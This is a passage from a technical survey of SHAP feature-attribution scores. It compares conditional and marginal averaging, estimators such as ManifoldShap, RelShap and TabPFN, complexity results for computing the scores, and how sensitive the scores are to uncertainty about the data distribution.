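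They use the same data to show that conditional scores can break linearity. In the model $y^2$, with $y$ as the only feature, $y$ scores 22.5. In the model $x$, with $x$ as the only feature, $y$ is absent and contributes 0. But in the combined model $y^2 + x$, whose output at $(5,5)$ is 30 and whose average is about 3.5, each feature scores 13.25, so the score of $y$ isn't the sum $22.5 + 0$ that linearity requires.

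This failure comes from changing the list of features. If we explain all three models with both features, $y$ scores 11.25 for the model $y^2$ and 2 for the model $x$, which add up to 13.25. The conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so linearity always holds when the feature list stays the same. The problem still arises in practice when a model averages several decision trees, because each tree may use different features. Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies even with two trees of depth two.

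Another of their examples shows that raising a feature can lower its conditional score even when the model's output increases with that feature. The model is $100x + y$, and the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. The score of $y$ is 16.1 at $(1,0)$ but $-7.9$ at $(1,1)$. These scores mostly reflect what the value of $y$ implies about $x$. In these data, $y = 0$ implies that $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the output, whereas $y = 1$ leaves $x$ uncertain.

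Sundararajan and Najmi also tested the conditional expectation on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements. They fitted a linear model that predicts how far the disease will progress in a year, using a method that sets many coefficients to zero. The model used only BMI, blood pressure and one of the blood measurements. The conditional expectation gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while a single baseline gave all seven a score of zero.

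A second experiment, from *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted whether a person would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI wasn't an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

Correlations don't affect the marginal scores of a linear model, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. The conditional scores move gradually as the correlation grows. The same paper simulates the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. If only features 2 and 3 are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, the definition gives

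$$\phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac12\rho, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac12\rho$$

With no correlation the scores are the coefficients, 2 and 3, and as the correlation approaches 1 both scores approach 2.5.

Frye and colleagues defend crediting a feature the model doesn't use, arguing that conditional scores measure the information in a feature, which doesn't depend on whether the formula contains it. If a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, its conditional expectation given some features is the best possible prediction from those features alone. They tested this on drug-use data, with a model that predicted from ten yes/no features whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much each feature added to accuracy. The results agreed with the original model's conditional scores. Without any retraining, conditional scores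 therefore come close to what Štrumbelj and Kononenko's abandoned retraining method measured.

The conditional expectation is useful for finding proxies for a feature that has been removed from a model. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, the marginal score of ethnicity is zero, but its conditional score can show that the decisions still correlate with ethnicity. That score would be misleading as evidence that the model uses ethnicity as an input. The choice of average therefore depends on whether the question is about which inputs the model uses or what its decisions correlate with.

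### Unique values and smoothing

Software has to estimate the conditional expectation from a sample. The obvious estimate of $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the rows that match the explained input on $S$. With continuous features, the explained input may be the only such row. Chen and colleagues' survey gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which probably only one person in the data has.

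If every value in the explained input is unique, the estimated scores of all $n$ features are equal, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. Whichever feature comes first in the order narrows the sample to a single row, so the estimate moves at once from the base value to $f(x)$. The other features add nothing. Since each feature comes first equally often,

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\emptyset)}{n}$$

for every feature, regardless of the model. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would give all ten features identical scores, including sex, which takes only two values in the original data.

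In the diabetes result, an unused feature's non-zero score could come from correlation or from a lack of matching rows, and exact matching in 442 patients doesn't separate the two. The mortality experiment is better evidence of the effect of correlation because it didn't match rows. It estimated the conditional expectation from the features' means and correlations, assuming the features follow a normal distribution.

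Estimating conditional expectations from matching rows can give misleading scores when too few rows match, even if the features are independent. Zhao and colleagues consider the model $10x_2$ with two independent normal features and a sample of 100 rows. One row, $(5,1)$, has an unusually high $x_1$, and the model's output there is 10. Since no other row has $x_1 = 5$, fixing $x_1$ appears to raise the expected output from about 0 to 10, and each feature scores about 5. The true scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. The proof that marginal and conditional expectations agree under independence therefore applies to exact distributions, not to estimates from matching rows. A sample of continuous uniform inputs would have the same problem, because almost every value would be unique.

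Smoothing partly remedies this by also counting rows whose values are close to those being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on either side. They had no clear way to choose between the two settings, which gave noticeably different scores for some features.

Smoothing also becomes less effective as $S$ grows. About 8% of a normally distributed feature's values lie within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean. In a sample of 442 people with independent features of this kind, someone at the mean of every feature would have about 35 matches on one feature, three on two features and usually none on three. Doubling the window raises these counts to about 70, 11 and two. Wider windows include more rows, but those rows match the explained values less closely. If the software keeps the explained values on $S$ and takes only the other features from nearby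 rows, a window that includes every row gives the marginal expectation.

Another approach is to train a second model that predicts the first model's output from any subset of features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lowest possible training error gives the same answer as exact matching, so a sufficiently flexible second model can reintroduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they added a pure noise feature that takes unusually high values in one row in a thousand. At those values, the second model gave the noise a high score, even though it was trained on the full data sets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a newer estimator that uses models pretrained on many tables.

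### Averages restricted to plausible inputs

Several proposals try to avoid impossible inputs without using the full conditional distribution. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, start from the marginal expectation and discard every composite input outside a plausible region $Z$:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,Y_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S,Y_{\bar S}) \in Z\big]$$

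ManifoldShap takes the marginal expectation over only the inputs in a chosen region. The region can contain the inputs whose probability density is above some threshold, or those that a classifier labels as real. A very large region gives back the ordinary marginal expectation. A smaller one makes the scores less sensitive to the model's behaviour on unusual inputs but moves them further from the marginal scores.

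They tested it on two normal features with a correlation of 0.85, a model that outputs $x_1$, and a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. They then changed the model outside the region by adding $5x_2$, which leaves its outputs on nearly all real inputs unchanged. The table gives the share of 500 points at which each method ranked feature 2 first:

| Method | Original model | Model changed outside the region |
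|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, which doesn't use feature 2, the conditional expectation ranked that feature first at more than 30% of points. These figures support ManifoldShap as a compromise for people who want scores close to the marginal ones. They don't show that ManifoldShap measures information better, because any high ranking of feature 2 counts as an error in this test.

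Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers for COMPAS data on criminal defendants and for data on crime in US communities. The classifiers used only race inside the plausible region, and outside it they used only two artificial features that were correlated with race. The marginal and conditional expectations ranked an artificial feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an artificial feature first. However, it had an advantage because it used the same region that determined where the classifiers switched features, whereas an auditor would have to guess the region.

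Discarding implausible inputs can also bring back credit for unused features. When two features are always equal, the plausible inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If we fix $x_2 = 1$, the only plausible filling is $x_1 = 1$, so for the model $x_1$, ManifoldShap gives both features a score of 1/4, as the conditional expectation does. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero if the region restricts each feature separately, as a rectangle does. But such a region can't exclude a combination of values that are each common on their own.

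In the hiring example, the restriction can remove credit from a feature the model needs. Suppose the model hires only men who lift well, and we exclude women who lift well. Being male then gets a score of 0 and lifting gets 0.5. Once we know that an applicant lifts well, being male adds nothing, because every plausible applicant who lifts well is a man. Being male also adds nothing before we know whether the applicant lifts well, because the marginal expectation fills in lifting without regard to sex.

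Yeh and colleagues keep the composite inputs but multiply the model's output by the density of the data. With a baseline $x'$, their Joint Baseline Shapley uses

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

An impossible input has density 0, so it contributes nothing. The paper proves that this value function is the only one that meets certain conditions on both the model and the data, one of which limits the effect of changing the model where data are rare. In the paper's experiments on census data, such changes barely affected the value function's scores.

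The drawback is that the scores explain the product of $f$ and $p$, and add up to the change in that product. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can mislead, using two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so multiplying by it cancels $x_1$, and the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero.

Results on photographs fit this reading. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly the output fell, both alone and multiplied by the density. Lower numbers mean a faster fall. For the output multiplied by the density, their method scored 0.207, an ordinary baseline 0.27 and a learned conditional expectation 0.348. For the output alone, the ordinary baseline did best at 0.504, and the other two scored 0.549 and 0.556.

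The most recent proposal, *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), takes its restrictions from databases. Its example is a 35-year-old whose loan application was rejected. The table records both age and life stage (young, middle or older), and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. The standard software fills in missing values from other applicants, so it can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". With this software, life stage received the highest score, 0.23. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever age is fixed at 35, which reduced the score of life stage to exactly 0 and ranked age first. Both calculations were exact, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

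Life stage has a nonzero marginal score, so the classifier does use it. Its RelShap score is zero because it adds no information once age is known. Lee and colleagues note that the score needn't be exactly zero in other cases, and life stage could still receive credit in orders where it comes before age.

Database rules are easier to check than an estimated density, and users can do so before applying them. However, the rules exclude only impossible combinations, not unlikely ones. RelShap can also infer rules from the data, but unique values again cause problems. If no two applicants have the same income, income appears to determine every other feature. One of RelShap's optional modes explicitly lets a unique value determine the other features, by tracing values back to the original records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so fixing age at 35 also fills in that applicant's employment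 and total transactions.

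## What each distribution costs to compute

Calculating one SHAP score from its definition for a model with 20 yes/no features requires comparing about 500,000 pairs of averages, and a single average can cover a million inputs. Each extra feature doubles both numbers. Some models allow a shortcut that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the reference distribution as well as the model.

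### Scores as a way of counting

Under uniform inputs, a Boolean classifier's scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the share of inputs it accepts, so computing all the scores is at least as hard as counting the accepted inputs. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions when each solution is quick to check, such as counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

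Counting the inputs that a formula accepts can be hard even when finding one is easy. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of conditions joined by OR, where each condition is a set of yes/no tests joined by AND. An input is accepted if it satisfies any one condition, so finding one is easy, but counting them all is #P-hard because the same input can satisfy several conditions. Computing SHAP scores for DNF formulas is therefore #P-hard too, even under uniform inputs.

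Approximation is also hard. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can reliably estimate these scores to within a chosen percentage. Such an algorithm does exist for counting the accepted inputs, but a score is a difference between averages, and a small percentage error in two nearly equal averages can be large compared with their difference. Arenas and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell which of two features has the lower score.

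These results are consistent with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling algorithm, which limits the absolute error. An estimate with an error of 0.01 is fine for a score of 0.4, but useless for a score of 0.00001 or for ranking two features whose scores differ by 0.00001.

### Circuits and decision trees

Counting becomes easy if the conditions can't overlap. Arenas and colleagues study classifiers written as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that have two properties:

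- Deterministic: no input makes two branches of the same OR gate true.
- Decomposable: the branches of an AND gate have no features in common.

Decision trees with yes/no features can be written this way, because no path tests the same feature twice and each input follows only one path. The earlier classifier for conference papers becomes "follows guidelines AND (deep result OR (no deep result AND new framework AND nice applications))". The condition "no deep result" doesn't change any decision, but it keeps the two branches from overlapping.

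The algorithm works upwards from the features to the output. For each gate, it lists how many inputs the gate accepts that agree with the explained input on exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on of the features below it. The lists follow simple rules:

- A feature that is 1 in the explained input has the list (0, 1), and one that is 0 has the list (1, 0).
- At a NOT gate, subtract each entry from the total number of inputs with that many agreements.
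- At an OR gate, add the lists. Nothing counts twice, because the branches don't overlap.
- At an AND gate, multiply the lists as if they were the coefficients of polynomials. Any input accepted by one branch can go with any input accepted by the other, because they share no features.

(The branches of an OR gate must cover the same features for this to work. If one branch lacks a feature, the algorithm adds a test that always passes, such as "nice applications or no nice applications".)

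To score "new framework" for a paper with all four qualities, we first fix that feature at "yes". The lists for the other three features are:

| Part of the circuit | List |
|---|---|
| Deep result, with or without nice applications | 0, 1, 1 |
| No deep result, but nice applications | 0, 1, 0 |
| Either of these | 0, 2, 1 |
| Either of these, and follows guidelines | 0, 0, 2, 1 |

With "new framework" fixed at "no", the second branch can never be true and the final list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The two final lists differ by one paper, which agrees with the explained paper on two features. (It follows the guidelines and has nice applications but no deep result.) This is the only case in which a new framework changes the decision, so Shapley's formula gives

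$$\phi = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{12}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac12\Big] \approx 0.057$$

The factor of 1/2 outside the brackets is the probability that a random paper lacks a new framework. Inside them, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12 are the Shapley weights for subsets of size 0, 1 and 2. The fractions 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 are the probabilities of drawing the deciding combination when none, one or both of the two agreeing features are fixed.

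For product distributions, entry $k$ is the gate's expected output with $k$ features fixed, summed over all sets of $k$ features below the gate, rather than a count. A feature that is 1 in the explained input, and 1 with probability $p$ in the reference distribution, starts with $(p, 1)$. The rules for the gates stay the same. Using real frequencies takes no more steps than using 1/2 for every feature, so speed is no reason to prefer uniform inputs for these classifiers. The 2021 paper extends the method to features with more than two values.

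The circuit must be both deterministic and decomposable, because dropping either requirement admits formulas whose satisfying assignments are #P-hard to count. Dropping determinism, for example, admits all DNF formulas. Researchers have converted some Bayesian classifiers, binary neural networks and random forests into circuits with both properties, but the conversion can take a long time.

### All the scores for the price of a few averages

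The circuit algorithm is an instance of a more general result. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that under product distributions, computing a model's SHAP scores is as hard as computing its expected output, up to a polynomial factor. The expected output is easy to get from the scores, since it equals $f(x)$ minus their sum. Getting the scores from expected outputs is harder, because the definition of a score involves exponentially many averages.

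Their proof changes the feature probabilities. Choose a number $z > 0$. For each feature independently, use the explained value with probability $z/(1+z)$ and otherwise draw a value from the original distribution. The result is another product distribution. The features that receive the explained value on purpose form a particular set $S$ with probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$, so the expected output $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ under the new distribution satisfies

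$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k, \qquad v_k = \sum_{|S|=k} v(S)$$

Computing the left side for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the $v_k$. For the OR model at $(1,1)$ under uniform inputs, each feature is 0 with probability $\tfrac12/(1+z)$ after the change. The left side is therefore

$$(1+z)^2 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34 + 2z + z^2$$

The coefficients are the base value of 3/4, the sum $v(\{1\}) + v(\{2\}) = 2$, and the prediction of 1. To get the score of a yes/no feature, we do this twice, once with the feature fixed at 1 and once at 0. Each time requires about as many averages as there are features, plus about $n^3$ steps to solve the equations. The altered probabilities are unequal even if the original distribution is uniform, so the method needs a model whose output is easy to average under any product distribution.

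Linear regression, decision trees and sums of decision trees all meet this condition. Logistic regression doesn't, although it differs from linear regression only in passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that its expected output and its SHAP scores are both #P-hard to compute, even under uniform inputs.

They prove this by reduction from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, three yes/no features can represent which numbers are included in a subset. With large enough weights, a logistic model outputs nearly 1 when the subset's sum reaches a chosen threshold and nearly 0 otherwise, so its average output is nearly the share of subsets that reach the threshold. Five of the eight subsets have a sum of at least 3, and three have a sum of at least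 4, so two have a sum of exactly 3, which is half the total: $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. Exact averages of two logistic models are therefore enough to find this count, and for long lists counting such splits is #P-hard.

The difficulty disappears if we explain the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds are the weighted sum itself, so the formula for linear models applies.

For other models too, SHAP scores are easier to compute for a sum than for a decision based on it. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) shows this for models that add up one function per feature. Their SHAP scores take polynomial time when the model outputs the sum, but are intractable when it outputs a class. Similarly, the scores are easy to compute for tree ensembles that add their trees' outputs and hard for those whose trees vote. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* shows why voting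 makes them hard, using a logical formula made of $m$ clauses that must all hold. One small tree checks each clause, and another $m-1$ trees always vote no. A yes majority then requires a yes from all $m$ clause-checking trees, so the ensemble accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, and counting those inputs is #P-hard.

The scores remain hard to compute even when a single baseline replaces the distribution. The paper adds a feature that must be 1 before any tree votes yes, and explains the input of all ones against a baseline of all zeros, so the composite inputs include every combination of zeros and ones. The added feature's score is positive exactly when some combination satisfies the formula, and deciding that is NP-hard.

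*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that for any fixed number of voting trees, the scores take polynomial time to compute under product distributions. But the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees, and the paper's hardness result suggests that this is unavoidable, even under uniform inputs.

### What dependence does to the cost

With dependent features, marginal and conditional scores can differ greatly in the computation they require as well as in value. Suppose a data set records whether each patient has flu, along with a list of symptoms. The symptoms are independent among patients with flu and among patients without it, which makes this a naive Bayes distribution. The model outputs the flu column, and the patient whose prediction is being explained has flu.

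The marginal scores are immediate: flu gets 1 minus its frequency, and every symptom gets 0. The conditional scores take into account what the symptoms say about flu. By Bayes' rule, each observed symptom $j$ adds a fixed amount $a_j$ to the log-odds of flu. For any set $S$ of symptoms, therefore,

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_0 + \sum_{j\in S} a_j)}}$$

This is a logistic regression whose inputs indicate which symptoms are in $S$, so averaging over subsets raises the same difficulty as before. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that deciding whether a conditional score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard under such distributions. Choosing a simpler model doesn't avoid this, because the model being explained only copies a single feature.

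The empirical distribution gives each row of a data set equal probability. Computing exact conditional scores is #P-hard under this distribution too, even for models that only output the value of one feature. A data set with 1,000 rows contains at most 1,000 possible inputs, but each subset $S$ of features selects its own group of matching rows, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

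Marginal scores avoid this problem because the same rows fill in the missing values for every subset. They are the average of the scores with each row as a baseline, so computing them for decision trees takes polynomial time. The 2020 paper on TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for tree models, presented it as a fast way to compute conditional scores. But Van den Broeck and colleagues' result means that no corrected version can compute those scores exactly in polynomial time unless #P problems can also be solved in polynomial time. The 2025 paper on the many Shapley values describes TreeSHAP as computing marginal scores.

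Conditional scores remain tractable under some kinds of dependence between features. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) study features that form a Markov chain, in which each feature depends directly only on the one before it, as might be roughly true of a borrower's monthly payment record. They prove that conditional scores can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and for weighted automata, which read the input one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each. Because conditional expectations are additive, the result also covers sums of trees and linear models with yes/no features.

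To compute a conditional expectation, we have to divide by the probability of the fixed values. In a Markov chain this probability splits into short pieces. If features 2, 5 and 9 are fixed, it is

$$P(x_2)\,P(x_5 \mid x_2)\,P(x_9 \mid x_5)$$

An algorithm can divide by one piece at a time as it moves along the chain. The theorem assumes that every transition has a positive probability, so it doesn't cover the example of two features that are always equal. The theorem also requires the features to have a natural order, which features such as age, income and postcode lack.

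In a hidden Markov model, each feature depends on an unobserved state, and the states form the chain. The probability of the fixed values is a sum over all possible paths through the states, and it no longer splits into separate factors. Hidden Markov models can also represent any empirical distribution, by using the row number as a hidden state that never changes. Conditional scores are therefore #P-hard under these models, even for decision trees. But *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that marginal and baseline scores take polynomial time for decision trees, sums of trees, linear regression and weighted automata. The marginal expectation ignores what the fixed values imply about the hidden states, so computing it doesn't require dividing by the probability of those values.

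The table below summarises these results. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

| Distribution | Score | Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Voting trees, sigmoid neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | Baseline | Polynomial | Hard |
| Uniform or product | Marginal and conditional (equal) | Polynomial | Hard |
| Empirical | Marginal | Polynomial | Hard |
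| Empirical | Conditional | Hard | Hard |
| Markov chain with positive probabilities | Conditional | Polynomial | Hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Marginal | Polynomial | Hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Conditional | Hard | Hard |

For the models in the last column, changing the distribution doesn't make the scores easier to compute. For the simpler models, the only scores that are hard to compute are some of the conditional ones, so replacing uniform inputs with realistic marginal averages keeps the running time polynomial.

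Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, strengthen the marginal results. They write both the model and the distribution as tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays multiplied in order. Tensor trains can represent hidden Markov models, decision trees, sums of trees and linear models. The Shapley weights also form a chain, so the calculation becomes one product. Processors can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on. With enough processors, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

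The same method also works for some binarized neural networks, in which all weights and activations are $+1$ or $-1$. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing marginal scores for binarized networks is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, regardless of depth. This is true for product distributions, empirical distributions and tensor trains, so the difficulty depends more on the shape of the network than on which of these distributions is used.

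### Estimating conditional scores

When conditional scores can't be computed exactly, software has to estimate $v(S)$ for each subset. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* divides the existing methods into two families. One family, Monte Carlo methods, draws values for the unfixed features and averages the model's outputs. The values can come from similar rows in the data, from a fitted distribution such as a multivariate normal, or from a generative model trained to fill in missing features. The crudest option ignores the fixed values when drawing the others, which gives the marginal expectation.

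Regression methods instead train a second model to predict the first model's output from the features in $S$, with squared error as the loss so that the best possible prediction is the conditional expectation. Separate regression trains one model per subset, and surrogate regression trains a single model for all subsets. Separate models are usually more accurate, but 14 features have 16,384 subsets, and training a neural network for each has been impractical.

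The 2026 paper avoids this by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, the paper gives TabPFN the columns in $S$ and the outputs of the model being explained.

The paper first tests this on artificial data with eight normally distributed features, where the true conditional scores are known. TabPFN had the lowest error within each family of regression methods. Methods that assume a normal distribution did better still, but that assumption was correct here, and they got noticeably worse when the data followed a different distribution. By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using one prediction instead barely affected accuracy and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

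For real data, nobody knows the true scores. The paper instead measures the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of $v(S)$, over all subsets and test inputs. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't reach zero, because some of the features are unknown. The table gives this error and the running time for four of the methods:

| Method | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features |
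|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the fixed values | 9.144 (4 min) | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.145 (4 h) |
| Generative neural network | 1.180 (11 h 48 min) | 0.128 (22 min) | 0.093 (6 h 10 min) |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 (2 h 31 min) | 0.143 (1 h) | 0.071 (9 h 21 min) |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.142 (4 min) | 0.125 (14 min) | 0.129 (29 min) |

The times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on CPUs. The error for abalone in the first row is large because the dataset's measurements are closely correlated. Error here is measured against the conditional expectation, so this result isn't evidence against marginal scores in general.

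TabPFN did best on the abalone and diabetes data, where the explained models are smooth. The wine model is a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and estimating with separate random forests gave just over half of TabPFN's error there. The paper calls TabPFN only slightly worse on such models, which seems generous for this data set. TabPFN came closer on census data with 14 features, where its error was 0.029 against 0.026 for the best tree-based method. The paper reports running times of three days for TabPFN and 35 days for the tree-based method. A version of TabPFN that makes one prediction instead of eight also reached 0.029, in under 11 hours.

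Surrogate regression with TabPFN was less successful. When TabPFN received complete rows as examples and then had to predict with whole columns missing, its error on the eight-feature abalone data was between about 6 and 7, probably because its training data contained few such cases. Removing the same columns from the examples reduced the error to about 1.2 but took longer.

All these experiments estimate $v(S)$ for every subset, so the number of estimates still doubles with each added feature. Thirty features would require more than a billion estimates, so the software would have to sample subsets as well, which adds a second source of error.

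## How far scores and rankings vary when the distribution is uncertain

Replacing uniform inputs with real frequencies requires knowing those frequencies. Suppose the clinic has records for only 100 patients, of whom 50 take the drug and 5 have kidney disease. Among all its patients, the true shares could plausibly be from 40% to 60% for the drug and from 2% to 11% for kidney disease. Cifuentes and colleagues propose computing the range of scores that such intervals allow, instead of a single score.

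### Score intervals

One method gives each binary feature an interval for the probability that it is 1. The intervals form a box, and each point in the box defines a product distribution. With $n$ features the box has $2^n$ corners, so with two features it is a rectangle with four corners.

The highest and lowest scores in the box always occur at corners, because the SHAP polynomial is linear in each probability. Moving one probability to the higher-scoring end of its interval therefore can't lower the score. Doing this for each feature in turn leads to a corner that scores at least as high as the starting point. The same argument works for the lowest score.

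For the patient who takes the drug and has healthy kidneys, the four corners give:

| Share taking the drug | Share with kidney disease | Score of taking the drug | Score of not having kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 2% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 11% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 11% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The score interval is 0.31 to 0.58 for the drug and 0.06 to 0.35 for healthy kidneys. The drug ranks first at three corners but second at the fourth, so 100 records aren't enough to settle the ranking. The records do rule out the uniform distribution, which lies well outside the box and gives scores of 0 and 1.5.

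Cifuentes and colleagues also study whether a feature's sign is ambiguous, meaning that its score is positive under one distribution in the box and negative under another. In the clinic, the drug's score changes sign when half of patients have kidney disease, so its sign would be ambiguous only if the interval for kidney disease extended to both sides of 50%. They also study whether one feature dominates another, meaning that it scores at least as high under every distribution in the box.

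The right test for dominance is to subtract one score from the other and check the sign of the difference at every corner, which works because the difference is also linear in each probability. Comparing score intervals isn't enough, because two features may reach their extremes at different corners. In the classifier that accepts an input if at most one of $x$, $y$ and $z$ is 1, $z$ outranks $x$ at the all-zeros input whenever $p_z > p_x$ and $p_y > 0$. If $p_x$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, $p_z$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and $p_y$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the score of $x$ ranges from 0.09 to 0.19 and that of $z$ from 0.11 to 0.27. These intervals overlap, but $z$ never scores below $x$.

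### Why the extremes are hard to find

Eight features give 256 corners, which are easy to check, but 30 features give over a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that finding the best corner is NP-hard even for decision trees, although the score at any one corner can be computed in polynomial time.

Their proof uses the vertex cover problem. Given a network of nodes joined by links, the problem asks whether we can choose at most $k$ nodes so that every link has a chosen node at one end or the other. In the proof, each node becomes a feature whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A corner of the box then represents a choice of nodes, where $p_u = 0$ means that we choose node $u$ and $p_u = 1$ means that we don't. Cifuentes and colleagues build a decision tree and an explained input for which one feature's score at a corner is

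$$-\sum_{\text{links } uv} p_u\,p_v\,I_{uv} \;-\; T_\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the number of chosen nodes. The product $p_up_v$ is 1 only if neither end of the link is chosen, so each uncovered link costs a penalty $I_{uv}$. The term $T_\ell$ grows with the number of chosen nodes. An extra feature makes the penalties so large that leaving a link uncovered never pays. The score can therefore reach $-T_k$ exactly when some choice of at most $k$ nodes covers every link, and a fast way to find the highest score would solve vertex cover.

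Similar constructions show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the sign of a feature's score is ambiguous, or whether the score is zero somewhere in the box. Deciding dominance is hard for a related reason. If we add a feature that the model ignores, its score is always 0, so another feature dominates it exactly when the other feature's score is never negative.

### The housing experiment

Cifuentes and colleagues tried the method on the California Housing data, which has 20,640 rows and eight features. They converted each numerical feature to yes or no, according to whether it was above its average, and recorded closeness to the ocean only as inland or not inland. A decision tree predicted whether the median house value was above average with 80.0% accuracy.

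To imitate someone who doesn't know the true frequencies, they drew a small share of the rows five times and recorded how often each feature was 1. Each feature's interval was the median of the five results, plus or minus their standard deviation. They repeated this with shares from 0.1% to 50% and computed the scores of 20 randomly chosen inputs at all 256 corners.

For one of these inputs, median income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features everywhere in the box, even when each draw contained only 0.4% of the rows (about 80). Their order varied, with income first at 4 of the 256 corners and closeness to the ocean first at the rest. When each draw contained 6.4% of the rows, their intervals no longer overlapped, and closeness to the ocean was always first. The order of longitude and latitude still varied with these larger draws, with latitude below longitude at 179 corners.

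Larger draws settled many, but not all, of the rankings for the 20 inputs. The top three features still depended on the distribution for 4 inputs with draws of 6.4%, and the full ranking still depended on it for 10 inputs with draws of 12.8%. The test is strict because it counts a ranking as uncertain if two features swap places anywhere in the box, even if their scores are nearly equal.

The boxes were also very small. A draw of 12.8% contains about 2,600 rows, so the sampling error in a feature's frequency is at most about one percentage point. Even changes this small can reorder the features for half of the inputs. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of replacing real frequencies with uniform ones, which can change a frequency by tens of percentage points. For a skewed feature such as population, far fewer than half of the rows may be above the average. The boxes also contain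 only product distributions, so they leave out any uncertainty about how the features depend on each other. Cifuentes and colleagues say there is no reason to expect independence in these data.

### Background samples of a hundred rows

Uncertainty about the distribution also affects software that averages over a background sample. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that the official SHAP documentation suggests 100 randomly drawn training rows are enough. A second draw of 100 rows gives different scores for the same model and input.

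The likely size of this difference is easy to estimate, because a marginal score is an average of single-baseline scores. If those scores have standard deviation $s$, then Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval for an average over $K$ rows as

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

In one example, a model predicts that people will rent 210 bikes in a certain hour. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day scored $-10$, with a confidence interval from $-36$ to 15, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1, which is ten times narrower and takes about a hundred times as many rows. The first interval was wide because the hour has a large effect when compared with most individual background rows, positive for some and negative for others. These effects nearly cancel in the average.

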